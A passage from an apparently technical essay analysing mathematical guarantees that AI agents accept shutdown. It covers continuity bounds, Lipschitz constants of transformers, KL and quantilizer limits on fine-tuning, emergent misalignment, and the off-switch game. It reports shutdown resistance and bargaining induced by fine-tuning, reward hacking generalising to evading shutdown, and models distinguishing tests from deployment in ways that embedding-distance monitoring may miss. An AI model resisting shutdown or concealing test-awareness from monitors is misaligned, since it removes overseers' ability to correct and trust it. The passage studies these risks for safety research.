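The two settings must have the same states and actions, but the embeddings may move and the environment may respond differently. Gunter and colleagues define the distance between the settings as

½ × |S| × b × (total movement of the embeddings) + (total change in the environment's transition probabilities).

|S| is the number of states, and b limits how steeply the token probabilities vary. If an embedding moves by a small distance r, the absolute changes in the token probabilities add up to at most br. The second term adds up absolute changes over every state, action and next state.

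The theorem concerns the undecided states, those outside the safe set from which the agent can still reach it. Let λ be the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of transition probabilities among these states. Over a long run, λ is roughly the factor by which the chance of still being undecided shrinks at each step. For small enough changes, the fall in the shutdown probability, divided by the distance between the settings, is less than

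(1 − λ)⁻¹ × (1 + (1 − λ)⁻¹) × (number of safe states).

The shutdown probability is therefore lower semicontinuous. But it can jump up, as it did when power cuts became possible in the robot's building, so it is not upper semicontinuous. The paper's abstract says the probability of not shutting down is lower semicontinuous, but the theorem and its proof are about the probability of shutting down, which is the one needed for a safety guarantee.

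The smallest useful example has three states: Undecided, Off and Failed. At each step, an agent in Undecided stays there with probability 0.9, shuts down with probability 0.09 and fails with probability 0.01. An agent that fails never shuts down, perhaps because it has locked the operator out. An agent in Undecided eventually shuts down with probability 0.09/(0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9.

If a change of setting moves 0.001 of probability from shutdown to failure, the shutdown probability falls by 0.01, to 0.089/0.1 = 0.89. The transition probabilities change by 0.002 in total, because one falls by 0.001 and another rises by 0.001. The fall in shutdown probability is therefore 0.01/0.002 = 5 times the total change. With λ = 0.9 and one safe state, the published bound on this ratio is 10 × 11 = 110, which would allow a fall of 110 × 0.002 = 0.22.

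### Testing the proof

Gunter and colleagues write the shutdown probability as a sum over the steps at which the agent might shut down, and keep only terms proportional to the change. The terms they drop can be large. If the example agent becomes more hesitant, so that it stays undecided with probability 0.95 and shuts down with probability 0.04, the shutdown probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, but the proportional terms give a fall of only 0.05. Dropping the other terms doesn't undermine a claim about arbitrarily small changes, but the theorem gives no bound on how small a change must be.

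The expansion also assumes that the order of matrix multiplication doesn't matter. Suppose an agent passes through states A, B and C and then always shuts down. If it now fails in A with a small probability η, its shutdown probability falls by η, but the formula in the proof gives no decrease.

Another step in the proof replaces a matrix with its largest eigenvalue, λ, to limit how much the matrix can enlarge a vector, but such a limit requires a norm. For example, an agent that always passes through 100 undecided states in a row has λ = 0, because it never returns to a state. The proof then replaces a matrix that adds up the effects of 100 steps with the number 1.

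An exact calculation avoids all three problems. Let h(s) be the probability of ever shutting down from state s, so that h is 1 in the safe set and 0 in failed states. In an undecided state, h is the average of its values in the next states, weighted by their probabilities. The same holds for the new shutdown probabilities, h′, with the new transition probabilities. Subtracting one equation from the other gives, for every undecided state s,

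h′(s) − h(s) = Σ P′(s, t) × [h′(t) − h(t)] + Σ δP(s, t) × h(t),

where both sums run over all next states t, P′ is the new transition probability and δP is the change in it. If failed states stay failed, h′ and h are equal in safe and failed states, so only undecided states matter in the first sum. Collecting the terms gives

h′ − h = (I − P′)⁻¹ δP h.

Here P′ contains only the new transitions among undecided states, and each entry of (I − P′)⁻¹ is the expected number of visits to one undecided state from another. The change in the shutdown probability is the expected number of visits to each state times the change in the agent's prospects on leaving it, summed over the states. The hesitant agent's prospects worsen by 0.005 per visit and it makes 20 visits on average, so its shutdown probability falls by 0.1. If a failed state gains a way to shut down, h′ can only be higher than the formula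 implies.

*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) gives a matching formula for changes of policy. It also proves that the undiscounted value is continuous among policies that give every action a positive probability. If the agent earns 1 on entering the safe set and nothing otherwise, this value is its shutdown probability. So if only the embeddings change and no token ever has probability zero, the shutdown probability cannot jump up either.

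The identity leads to a simpler bound. The changes in the probabilities of leaving a state add up to zero, and h lies between 0 and 1, so the agent's prospects in a state worsen by at most half the sum of the absolute changes there. The expected number of visits to any state is at most 1/(1 − λ′), where λ′ is the new value of λ. This holds because the visits to a state are highest when the agent starts there, which puts the largest number on the diagonal, and no diagonal entry of a matrix without negative entries exceeds its largest eigenvalue. The fall is therefore at most ½‖δP‖/(1 − λ′), where ‖δP‖ is the total absolute change over all undecided states. For small changes, λ′ is close to λ, so to first order the bound is

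½‖δP‖/(1 − λ).

Neither this bound nor the identity appears in Gunter and colleagues' paper, but both follow from standard algebra for Markov chains. The bound also rescues the theorem, since it is stricter than the published one. For the agent with 100 undecided states, a new failure chance of 0.001 in each state makes ‖δP‖ equal to 0.2. The bound is then 0.1, and the true fall is about 0.095. In the three-state example the new bound is exact, and the gap between the two widens as the agent takes longer to decide:

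| Chance of staying undecided (λ) | Rate from the new bound | Published rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 110 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 10,100 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 1,001,000 |

A developer also needs a guarantee for a change of a specific size. Let N be the longest expected time the agent spends undecided from any starting state in the old setting, and let ρ be the largest total change in any single undecided state's transition probabilities. If Nρ is below 1, the fall is at most ½Nρ/(1 − Nρ). With N = 10 and ρ = 0.002, this bound is 0.0102, compared with a true fall of 0.01.

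### The number of states

The factor |S| in the published distance is unnecessary. When a state's embedding moves, Gunter and colleagues bound the change in each next state's probability separately, then add these bounds over all states. But the token probabilities change by at most br in total, and this change is divided among the next states. The transition probabilities from that state therefore also change by at most br in total, however many states there are.

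The published distance also adds up the movement of every state, including those the agent almost never visits. Suppose the hotel's system has 1,000 states, one of them safe, and every embedding moves by r. Conversations only get longer, so no state repeats and λ is 0. The distance is ½ × 1,000 × b × 1,000r = 500,000br. The published rate is 2, so the bound on the fall is 1,000,000br. By the exact identity, each visit adds at most ½br to the fall, so if conversations continue for an average of 200 more tokens, the fall is at most 100br. To keep the fall to at most 0.01, br must be at most 0.0001 by this calculation and 0.00000001 by the published one.

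Real conversations have far more than a thousand states. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible replies of 200 tokens, so the published bound becomes meaningless. The identity, however, requires only the states that the agent is likely to visit.

It is also unaffected by changes that make no difference to shutdown. Switching from "Certainly" to "Of course", for example, may change the token probabilities a great deal without making the model less likely to shut down. If every possible next token leaves the shutdown probability between 0.98 and 0.99, choosing the wrong token lowers that probability by at most 0.01, a hundredth of the largest possible loss when it can range from 0 to 1.

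### How steeply token probabilities can change

That leaves b. A function is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than some fixed multiple of the change in its input, and the smallest such multiple is its Lipschitz constant. Gunter and colleagues call a bounded derivative a strong restriction, but they think language models, and models trained with backpropagation in general, satisfy it.

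The general claim is wrong unless the inputs are bounded. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, studied self-attention, the component that lets each position in a text draw on the others. If one position's vector is zero, that position gives equal attention to every position. A small change to the vector then shifts its attention at a rate that grows with the spread of the other vectors, and this rate has no upper limit if those vectors can be arbitrarily large. Kim and colleagues note that standard self-attention is Lipschitz on bounded inputs, with a constant that depends on the range of the inputs.

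That is enough for b to exist, because a finite set of texts has bounded embeddings, as *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) points out. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) proves that the components of a standard transformer, the design behind most language models, are Lipschitz on bounded regions. It also restates the rule that when one component feeds into another, their Lipschitz constants multiply.

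Multiplying constants over many layers gives enormous numbers. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 145 million parameters while limiting the size of their weights. A model with a Lipschitz bound below 10 predicted 21% of tokens correctly on internet text, against 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, they had to let the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. If b were that large, the embeddings in the 200-token example could move by no more than about 10⁻²⁶⁸, which is far below the smallest positive number in single-precision arithmetic, about 10⁻⁴⁵.

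The true constant is probably far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues found that the largest activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was only 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, which suggests that the model runs far from the worst case. But the true constant is hard to compute, since *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026) notes that computing a Lipschitz constant exactly is NP-hard. Gunter and colleagues' remark that the maximum gradient "can be efficiently computed from the neural network specification" is therefore too optimistic for a whole network.

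Longer texts make the problem worse. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) reports that the Lipschitz constant of self-attention grows with the square root of the text's length in the worst case, and at least as fast as the fourth root of the length on real data. Going from 100 tokens to a million would multiply the constant by 100 at the first rate and by 10 at the second.

Sensitivity at a single point is easier to measure. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (Islam, Villarreal and colleagues, 2026) reports that for the prompt "The capital of France is", moving the input embedding in the most sensitive direction moves the final hidden state up to 615 times as far, compared with about 0.000000003 times as far in the least sensitive direction. These figures describe only one prompt, and the theorem needs a limit for every state and the points near it. Newer work looks for limits that hold in a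 small region. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter local bound for self-attention from how the model spreads its attention. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) finds that attention can be very sensitive even when it is moderately concentrated, and becomes insensitive only when nearly all of it falls on one position.

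The choice of layer can partly solve this problem. Gunter and colleagues favor middle layers, which can be taken to represent the model's understanding of its input. At a middle layer, however, the next token depends on the activations at every position, so conversations of different lengths have embeddings of different sizes. At the last layer, a single vector of fixed size determines the token probabilities. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) describes the derivative of these probabilities with respect to the vector. This derivative depends only on the current probabilities and the model's output weights, so b is at most half the largest distance between the output weights of any two tokens, which a developer can calculate easily. But if the earlier layers magnify a small difference in wording, the last-layer vectors move further apart, and the sensitivity appears in the measured movement instead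 of in b.

Redesigning the model would reduce the sensitivity itself. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* describes a transformer whose output, for a fixed context of any length, never changes by more than the query does. The paper proves that such models can approximate every function with the same property on a bounded domain. It does not prove that they can match ordinary language models, which may need to respond more sharply. Newhouse and colleagues saw a loss of accuracy under a strict limit, which suggests that the restriction reduces performance.

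### Rounding and near ties

A computer rounds every intermediate result, so the program that runs only approximates the smooth function in the theorem. Islam and colleagues changed embeddings in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B in tiny steps. Most steps left the final hidden state unchanged, but a few made it jump, so the program has no useful derivative at that scale.

The jumps may not matter much for a model that samples each token from its probabilities. The largest total drift in the final hidden state ranged from about 0.0001 to 0.015 across the models and sets of prompts. If rounding shifts the token probabilities by a total of 0.0001 at each step, it lowers the probability of shutdown in a 200-token conversation by at most 0.01.

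But many systems always choose the most likely token, so when two tokens are nearly tied, a rounding error can decide which one wins. Islam and colleagues found that, close to such a tie, about 16% of neighboring points on a very fine grid had different winners. The policy jumps at a tie, so no finite b exists there and the theorem doesn't apply. If one of the tied tokens begins a refusal, the shutdown probability can drop suddenly. Software that discards all tokens below some probability has the same problem at the cutoff.

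Changing one token can change the rest of a conversation. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) slightly altered the prompt embeddings of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters and let it generate text deterministically. The runs diverged in jumps, which the researchers regard as a sign of chaos. In their analysis, self-attention and the feed-forward layers amplify small differences, while normalization and residual connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged, counteract this growth. Two quite different replies can both end in shutdown, so diverging text is not necessarily a safety failure. Testing stability in the sense of the theorem would require measuring how often the altered runs still shut down.

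### When the model can tell a test from deployment

Deployment can also change how often each kind of conversation occurs. The effect is easy to bound because the overall shutdown probability is an average over starting conversations, weighted by how likely each one is. If 2% of the starting conversations are replaced by others, the shutdown probability falls by at most 0.02. Gunter and colleagues first state this limit using the Euclidean distance between the two starting distributions, which is too small. If 200 equally likely starting conversations that always lead to shutdown are replaced by 200 equally likely ones that never do, the shutdown probability falls from 1 to 0, although the Euclidean distance is only 0.1. The correct limit is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which is 1 in this example.

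The guarantee is harder to maintain for a model that can distinguish tests from real use, as Gunter and colleagues acknowledge. A developer can try to make test inputs similar in meaning to those in deployment, so that their embeddings lie close together. But a more capable model detects more of the remaining differences, such as a hotel with no real guests or a manager whose requests are unusually tidy. Its embeddings of the two kinds of input then move apart. This weakens the bound on the shutdown probability, so the guarantee is likely to be weakest for the most capable models, where it is most needed.

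They reply that a developer can at least detect this, because the distance between embeddings can be measured directly. That is an advantage over a theorem about near-optimal agents, which requires knowing a goal that nobody can observe. A large distance means that the guarantee no longer covers deployment, but the model may still accept shutdown, since the embeddings may differ for harmless reasons such as the guests' language.

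A small distance is reassuring only if b is small too. In Islam and colleagues' example, moving the embedding by 0.01 could shift the final hidden state by about 6 in one direction and by almost nothing in another. A model could therefore represent "this is a test" by a slight shift in a sensitive direction, and the measured distance would barely change. The developer also needs samples of real deployment inputs to measure the distance, and these may not include a rare request that matters for shutdown. Gunter and colleagues think their result is most useful in systems where developers deliberately keep the two kinds of input alike so that the model cannot tell when they are monitoring it. In such a system, a growing distance between the embeddings would be a warning that the model may be able to tell the inputs apart.

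## Further training: how far a safe policy may move

Suppose the hotel uses records of good customer service to fine-tune the language model that runs its booking system. The system, the requests and the surroundings stay the same, and only the model's token probabilities change. Whether the model still accepts shutdown depends on how far those probabilities move, and some ways of measuring that movement give much stronger guarantees than others.

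### Small shifts at every step

The model counts as failing if it has not shut down within H tokens of a request. If fine-tuning changes the token probabilities by at most τ in total variation at each step, the chance of failure rises by at most Hτ.

This is because we can have the old and new models answer the same request with shared random draws, arranged so that they pick the same token as often as possible. If their probabilities differ by τ at each token, they can agree on that token with probability 1 − τ. Over H tokens, the chance that they ever disagree is therefore at most Hτ. Until they disagree, they write the same text and get the same responses, so the new model can fail where the old one succeeds only after a disagreement.

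With τ = 0.001 and H = 100, the failure rate can rise by at most 10 percentage points. The actual increase can come close to that limit. If the old model always shuts down, and the new one has a 0.001 chance at each of the 100 tokens of starting a command that locks the operator out, the new one fails with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

As with a changed environment, only the states the model is likely to reach matter, so τ can be an average over the old model's replies to shutdown requests. A developer can measure this average by running the old and new models on those replies and comparing the probabilities they assign to each next token.

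A total variation limit is too coarse for rare failures, because it treats a rise from 0 to 1% like a rise from 50% to 51%. To keep the increase below one in a million over 100 tokens, τ would have to be below 0.00000001. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) also proves that when an agent maximizes reward under such a limit, the only actions that become more likely are those optimal for the reward. If a flawed reward favors refusing shutdown, the agent therefore shifts as much probability to refusing as the limit allows, even if it started from a perfectly trustworthy policy.

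### What a KL limit allows

Let p be the old model's failure rate, q the new model's, and K the KL divergence of the new model from the old one over a whole reply. K is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the new model's replies. Sorting the replies into two groups, those that fail and those that shut down, can only reduce the divergence, so

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ K.

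No better guarantee is possible from K and p alone. A model that multiplies the probability of every failing reply by q/p, and of every other reply by (1 − q)/(1 − p), reaches the limit exactly. For an old failure rate of one in a million, the inequality gives:

| KL limit for the whole reply, in nats | Highest possible new failure rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.023% |
| 0.01 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
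| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |

Above 13.8 nats, the natural logarithm of a million, failure can become certain. At 0.1 nats, Pinsker's inequality, the usual way to turn a KL limit into a total variation limit, would allow the failure rate to rise by 22 percentage points. The two-outcome inequality is much stricter, but it still allows a rare failure to become about 12,000 times as common. To guarantee that the rate at most doubles, the developer would have to keep K below 0.0000004 nats.

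The direction of the divergence also matters. K averages over what the new model does, so it rises when the new model does things the old model hardly ever did. Such behavior has little effect on the reverse divergence, which averages over what the old model did. A limit of 1 nat on the reverse divergence would let the failure rate rise from one in a million to 63%.

The usual KL penalty can give a stronger guarantee than a limit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) shows that under the best policy for a penalty of β per nat, each reply's probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β). *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reaches the same formula by treating the original model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. The formula implies that if rewards lie between 0 and 1, no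 reply becomes more than exp(1/β) times as likely. With β = 0.2 this factor is 148, so a failure rate of one in a million stays below 0.015%. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the bound rises to 2.2%. With β = 0.001, the coefficient in Xu's training run, the formula gives no useful bound. It also assumes that training finds the best policy, which real training may not do.

Gunter and colleagues suggest that future work use KL divergence as the distance in their theorem on fixed policies, so that the theorem would cover fine-tuning a base language model on human feedback. The two-outcome inequality is a simple result of this kind. It doesn't require counting states, computing an eigenvalue or limiting how steeply the token probabilities vary, but, as the table shows, it guarantees little unless K is tiny.

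### Capping the ratio

If no reply can become more than c times as likely as before, the failure rate rises by at most a factor of c, so a rare failure stays rare. Jessica Taylor's quantilizer has this property. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a safer alternative to agents that maximize utility. A quantilizer takes the actions that a base policy might choose, ranks them by utility, and picks one at random from the top share, in proportion to their original probabilities. If the share is 1%, no action becomes more than 100 times as likely, and a failure rate of one in a million rises to at most one in 10,000.

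This quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is ln 100, or 4.6 nats. A developer who knew only that figure could not rule out a failure rate of 38%. The quantilizer fails far less often because it raises the probability of every action in the top 1% by the same factor of 100, while a KL limit allows the agent to raise the probability of a few very rare actions by much more.

The cap has to apply to whole replies, because if each token may become 1.1 times as likely, a 100-token reply can become nearly 14,000 times as likely.

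*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it. The pick is very likely safe even though nobody has checked that apple. But the heap must contain few rotten apples, and the paper also raises the question of where such trusted distributions come from. For shutdown, this means the base policy must already accept nearly every request.

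A cap also limits good behavior. If only one in a million of the base model's replies solves a hard problem, a cap of 100 lets the new model solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly argues that weaker optimization is unlikely to add enough safety to justify the lost performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. This objection is weaker if the developer caps only the replies to shutdown requests, where the hotel doesn't need exceptional ingenuity, but the developer then needs a reliable way to recognize those requests.

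### When the reference is an imitation

All these limits compare the new model with a reference model. For a language model, the reference usually comes from training on human text, so it only imitates the people whose behavior the operator trusts. Cohen and colleagues use an example like this one to show that a model can be close to an imitator without being close to the original. Suppose a trusted receptionist never refuses shutdown, but a model that imitates her refuses 5% of the time. The KL divergence of the receptionist from her imitator, which is the direction that imitation training reduces, is only 0.05 nats. A fine-tuned model that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the receptionist, because the model sometimes refuses shutdown and she never does.

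Their main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computable explanation of the human actions it has observed, favoring shorter ones. After any event that has never happened before, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward, according to the imitator's own predictions of the world, and has only a limited KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of the agent's life. The limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the utility function, the new event and the target value, and not on how safely the people behaved or how long the agent goes on acting.

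The proof takes any explanation of the people's behavior and adds a clause under which they maximize this utility function after the new event. The event has never occurred, so the altered explanation fits the past as well as the original. It is longer by a fixed number of bits, Δ, so it keeps at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight. When an agent starts maximizing after the event, it diverges from the imitator, which gives this explanation little weight. But the agent's actions then make the explanation more credible, and the imitator increasingly predicts that the maximizing will continue. Most of the KL divergence therefore comes from the switch, however long the agent keeps going.

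For shutdown, the new event might be the first request to arrive on a leap day, when the people had never accepted or refused one. If refusing is the way to earn nearly the highest reward, the limit on KL divergence may allow the agent to refuse.

More data on people's behavior helps very little. Events that appear in the data are no longer new, but other simple events still haven't happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event that hasn't yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

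The researchers tested part of the argument on the language model Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in conversations of 256 tokens, and the base model played the student. The agent earned more reward when a sentiment classifier rated the student's answers as more positive. The agent's design limited its KL divergence from the base model to 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The researchers ran three agents with the 20-nat limit and four with the 10-nat limit, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to earn much reward.

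The agents learned to say nothing, because an empty answer from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence from the teacher tended to produce silence from the student. They used most of their KL budget in the first few replies, after which the base model predicted further silence. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching better than that of the 20-nat agents 88.7% of the time and better than that of the 10-nat agents 84.7% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 20-nat agents left a larger share of their replies empty. Their 20 nats over 256 tokens come to less than 0.08 nats per token, so a low KL divergence per token is poor evidence of safety.

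The experiment used one reward and six trained agents, and silence is much less serious than refusing shutdown. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it also did not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple to describe. But it shows an agent making a lasting change in its behavior within a small KL budget, which is the step in the theorem that matters most for fine-tuning.

The proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible explanations of the trusted person's behavior and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks for help. With a suitable cutoff for plausibility, the set contains the true explanation with high probability. If it does, any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit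 of the person, so an agent with a finite limit never refuses shutdown if the person never would.

If the person refuses one request in a million, the two-outcome inequality still applies, and a limit of 1 nat allows the agent to refuse 9.5% of requests. Pessimism removes the error that comes from imitation, but KL limits remain weak against rare failures. Nobody can yet compute the ideal version, and Cohen and colleagues present no experiment with it. They cite a proof that the agent's requests for help become rare, in the sense that the cubes of their probabilities have a finite sum over unlimited time.

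### One update after another

Small permitted changes can add up over many training updates. Suppose the hotel fine-tunes its model three times, each time allowing a KL divergence of up to 0.1 nats from the previous version. A failure rate of one in a million can rise to 1.2%, then to 8.7%, then to 24%. If the hotel instead limits every version to 0.3 nats from the original model, the rate can reach at most 3.2%. The developer should therefore measure divergence from the version whose safety it tested.

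*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) aims to guarantee safety at every update of a neural network policy. The agent has a cost as well as a reward, and the cost could be 1 for each failure to shut down. Each update looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward, subject to limits on the estimated cost and on the KL divergence from the current policy. The cost estimate uses samples from the current policy, so it is reliable only if the new policy stays close to the current one (*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, 2020).

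A short calculation bounds the error in this estimate for shutdown. The estimate accounts for the new policy's choices in each state but assumes that the new policy reaches the same states as the old one. After t steps, the two policies have diverged with probability at most tτ. In any state, the change in choices alters the chance of failure by at most τ. The resulting errors over H steps add up to less than (Hτ)², which is 0.01 when τ = 0.001 and H = 100. If the estimate is computed exactly and predicts no failures, the true failure rate is below 1%, compared with the 10% that the simple bound allows.

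This guarantee holds over many updates only if the developer measures the failure rate again after each one. Without new measurements, ten updates of this size could raise the failure rate by 10 × 0.1 = 1, so the guarantee would no longer rule out any failure rate. But measuring a rare failure takes many runs. After every update, the developer would need about three million runs without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million.

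If an update exceeds the cost limit, the next one may have no solution that meets both limits. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) addresses this by first updating the policy to increase reward, then projecting it back towards the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. Achiam and colleagues ran an approximation of the algorithm that has the guarantee, and they claim only that it approximately satisfied the constraints in their experiments, which used networks with thousands of parameters.

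Some agents may keep learning while people use them, but Gunter and colleagues' theorems assume a fixed policy. They handle this by counting the agent's changing weights as part of the state, so that a fixed rule determines both how the agent acts and how it learns. The theorems then apply in principle, but there are far more states, since even a single 16-bit weight multiplies their number by 65,536.

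### What fine-tuning does to language models

Experiments show that narrow training can change a model's behavior far outside the subject of that training. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the best-known case, in which Betley and other researchers fine-tuned models to write code with hidden security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, such as suggesting self-harm when asked an everyday question about lifestyle. This effect, called emergent misalignment, was strongest in large models such as GPT-4o and much weaker in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Later researchers produced it in models with only half a billion parameters.

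The original evaluation asked each model only eight questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeats it with 240 prompts in eight categories. Models trained on insecure code for 40 steps became misaligned, but stopping earlier let them learn the task without becoming misaligned. This supports the view that how far training moves a model matters, although the number of steps measures that distance only roughly.

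Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trained a model for 24 steps on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, which the model could pass by cheating, and trained comparison models in the same environment with the loopholes closed. It also trained models on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described such cheating as compatible with good behavior, but this did not prevent emergent misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues note that even harmless examples of cheating can be enough to cause it, and the *School of Reward Hacks* experiments of August 2025 reportedly found that training on such examples generalized to evading shutdown.

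The most direct evidence on shutdown comes from Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They searched automatically for small datasets that look like ordinary training data but make a model show one of eight unwanted behaviors, including resistance to shutdown. Each dataset has about 150 prompts and responses. After fine-tuning a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on a dataset, they gave it 80 prompts, most of which announced that it would soon be shut down, paused or replaced. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each answer from 0 (no resistance) to 1 (clear resistance, such as bargaining or trying to delay the decision).

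Before fine-tuning, the model's average score was below 0.06. Ye and colleagues selected 64 datasets for a study with human readers, and about 43 of these (67%) raised the score above the 95% confidence interval for the original model. The search had aimed for resistance to shutdown in only eight of them, and in the rest for other behaviors, such as talking like a person from the nineteenth century or preferring academic careers.

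The search had selected these 64 datasets for their strong side effects, so they are not a fair sample of ordinary training data. Ye and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning may simply have made the model more willing to discuss its own shutdown, since the original model often answered with a disclaimer or a standard refusal. The prompts tested only what the model wrote in a single reply, so a high score does not show that it would keep itself running if it had the means. The scores were often modest, and some datasets did not have the same side effect when the researchers trained on them again.

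The result still undermines the idea that developers can judge the risk by reading the data. When 21 machine-learning researchers in the study guessed which behavior each dataset would produce, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Such effects also occur outside artificial datasets. Ye and colleagues cite a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7, which turned out after deployment to have made the model less honest.

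### Small datasets and small policy changes

None of these findings contradicts the bounds, because a small dataset can produce a large change in policy. A measured change in behavior sets a minimum for how far the policy moved. Suppose fine-tuning raises a model's average resistance score from 0.06 to 0.2. Its answers to those prompts must then have changed by at least 0.14 in total variation, on average, and the two-outcome inequality gives a KL divergence of at least 0.11 nats. Ye and colleagues report the behavior but not how far the policy moved, so their results cannot show how close the bounds come to what happens in practice.

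The number of weights that change is a poor measure of how far the policy has moved. In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), fine-tuning on 10,000 examples left at most about one in 100,000 of the attention and feed-forward weights unchanged, but many small changes may alter the policy greatly or hardly at all. Kaczér and colleagues cite an explanation of emergent misalignment in which behaving badly in general takes a smaller change in the weights than behaving badly on only one narrow task. A developer who keeps the weights close to their old values might therefore make the broad change more likely.

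Restricting the policy itself seems to work better. Kaczér and colleagues tested several defenses on four datasets that cause emergent misalignment: bad code and bad legal, medical and security advice. A KL penalty towards the original model was quite effective, but it also made the model worse at learning a harmless arithmetic task that required it to behave differently. The method with the best results overall mixed ordinary examples into the training data, using ones that aligned models predict much better than misaligned models do.

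The bounds do not explain why the penalty worked, because Kaczér and colleagues calculated the KL divergence on the fine-tuning data. A small divergence on questions about code does not limit what the model does when somebody asks it to shut down. Kaczér and colleagues also cite work by other researchers in which a little further training without the penalty was enough to bring the misalignment back.

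To apply the bounds, a developer would have to measure the divergence on shutdown requests. Most of it would probably come from harmless changes in wording, which alone could add up to several nats. The developer can instead test directly whether the model accepts shutdown. If the fine-tuned model accepts 10,000 requests in a row, its failure rate on requests of that kind is below 0.03% with 95% confidence. To prove the same limit from the KL divergence, for a model that used to fail once in a million requests, the divergence would have to be below 0.0014 nats.

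## Agents that defer because they are unsure of the goal

An agent that treats its reward as settled learns nothing about the reward from a request to shut down. Some researchers therefore propose agents that are uncertain what people want and treat such a request as evidence about it. Their standard model is the assistance game, also known as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). A person and a robot share one utility function, but only the person knows it. The robot tries to maximize this function while learning about it from the person's actions.

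### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies shutdown with a simple assistance game. A robot is considering an action but doesn't know how much it is worth to the human. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

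Suppose a hotel's booking system finds two reservations in the same name and considers canceling one. Canceling is worth +1 if the reservation is a duplicate and −1 if the guest wants both rooms. The system assigns a probability p, above one half, to the reservation being a duplicate. Canceling without asking the manager is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. A manager who knows the truth and never errs allows only the good cancellations, so asking is worth p. This is more than 2p − 1 unless p is exactly 1, so the system should ask even if it is very confident.

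Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, whatever the robot believes about the action's value, deferring to a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This is because a rational human stops the robot only when the action would do harm, so a robot with the same goal as the human loses nothing by being stopped.

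Now suppose that the manager gives the wrong answer with probability h. Asking is then worth p(1 − h) − (1 − p)h = p − h. The system defers when p − h is at least 2p − 1, or in other words when

h ≤ 1 − p.

The system's own chance of being wrong is 1 − p, so it defers exactly when the manager is wrong no more often than the system is.

| Confidence that the action is good (p) | Value of acting at once | Value of asking a manager who never errs | Highest error rate at which the system defers |
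|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1% |

The margin in favor of deferring is 1 − p − h, where p is the system's confidence that its action is right and h is the manager's error rate. At p = 0.9 and h = 0.05, the margin is 0.05, so the system keeps deferring if a small error raises its confidence by less than 0.05. At p = 0.99, the margin is at most 0.01, even if the manager never makes a mistake.

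The same condition determines whether the system obeys a refusal that it could still ignore. If p, the probability that the cancellation is good, is 0.99 and the manager errs 5% of the time, a refusal lowers that probability only to 0.84, so the system would cancel anyway.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives the value of acting and of deferring for any belief the robot holds and any pattern of human error. If an action has probability p of being good and gaining G, and otherwise loses L, and the human misjudges it with probability h, the robot defers when pGh ≤ (1 − p)L(1 − h), provided that acting at once is better than switching off. With p = 0.99 and G = 1, raising L from 1 to 10 raises the human error rate the robot tolerates from 1% to about 9%. An agent that recognizes how bad its mistakes could be therefore keeps deferring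 at higher rates of human error.

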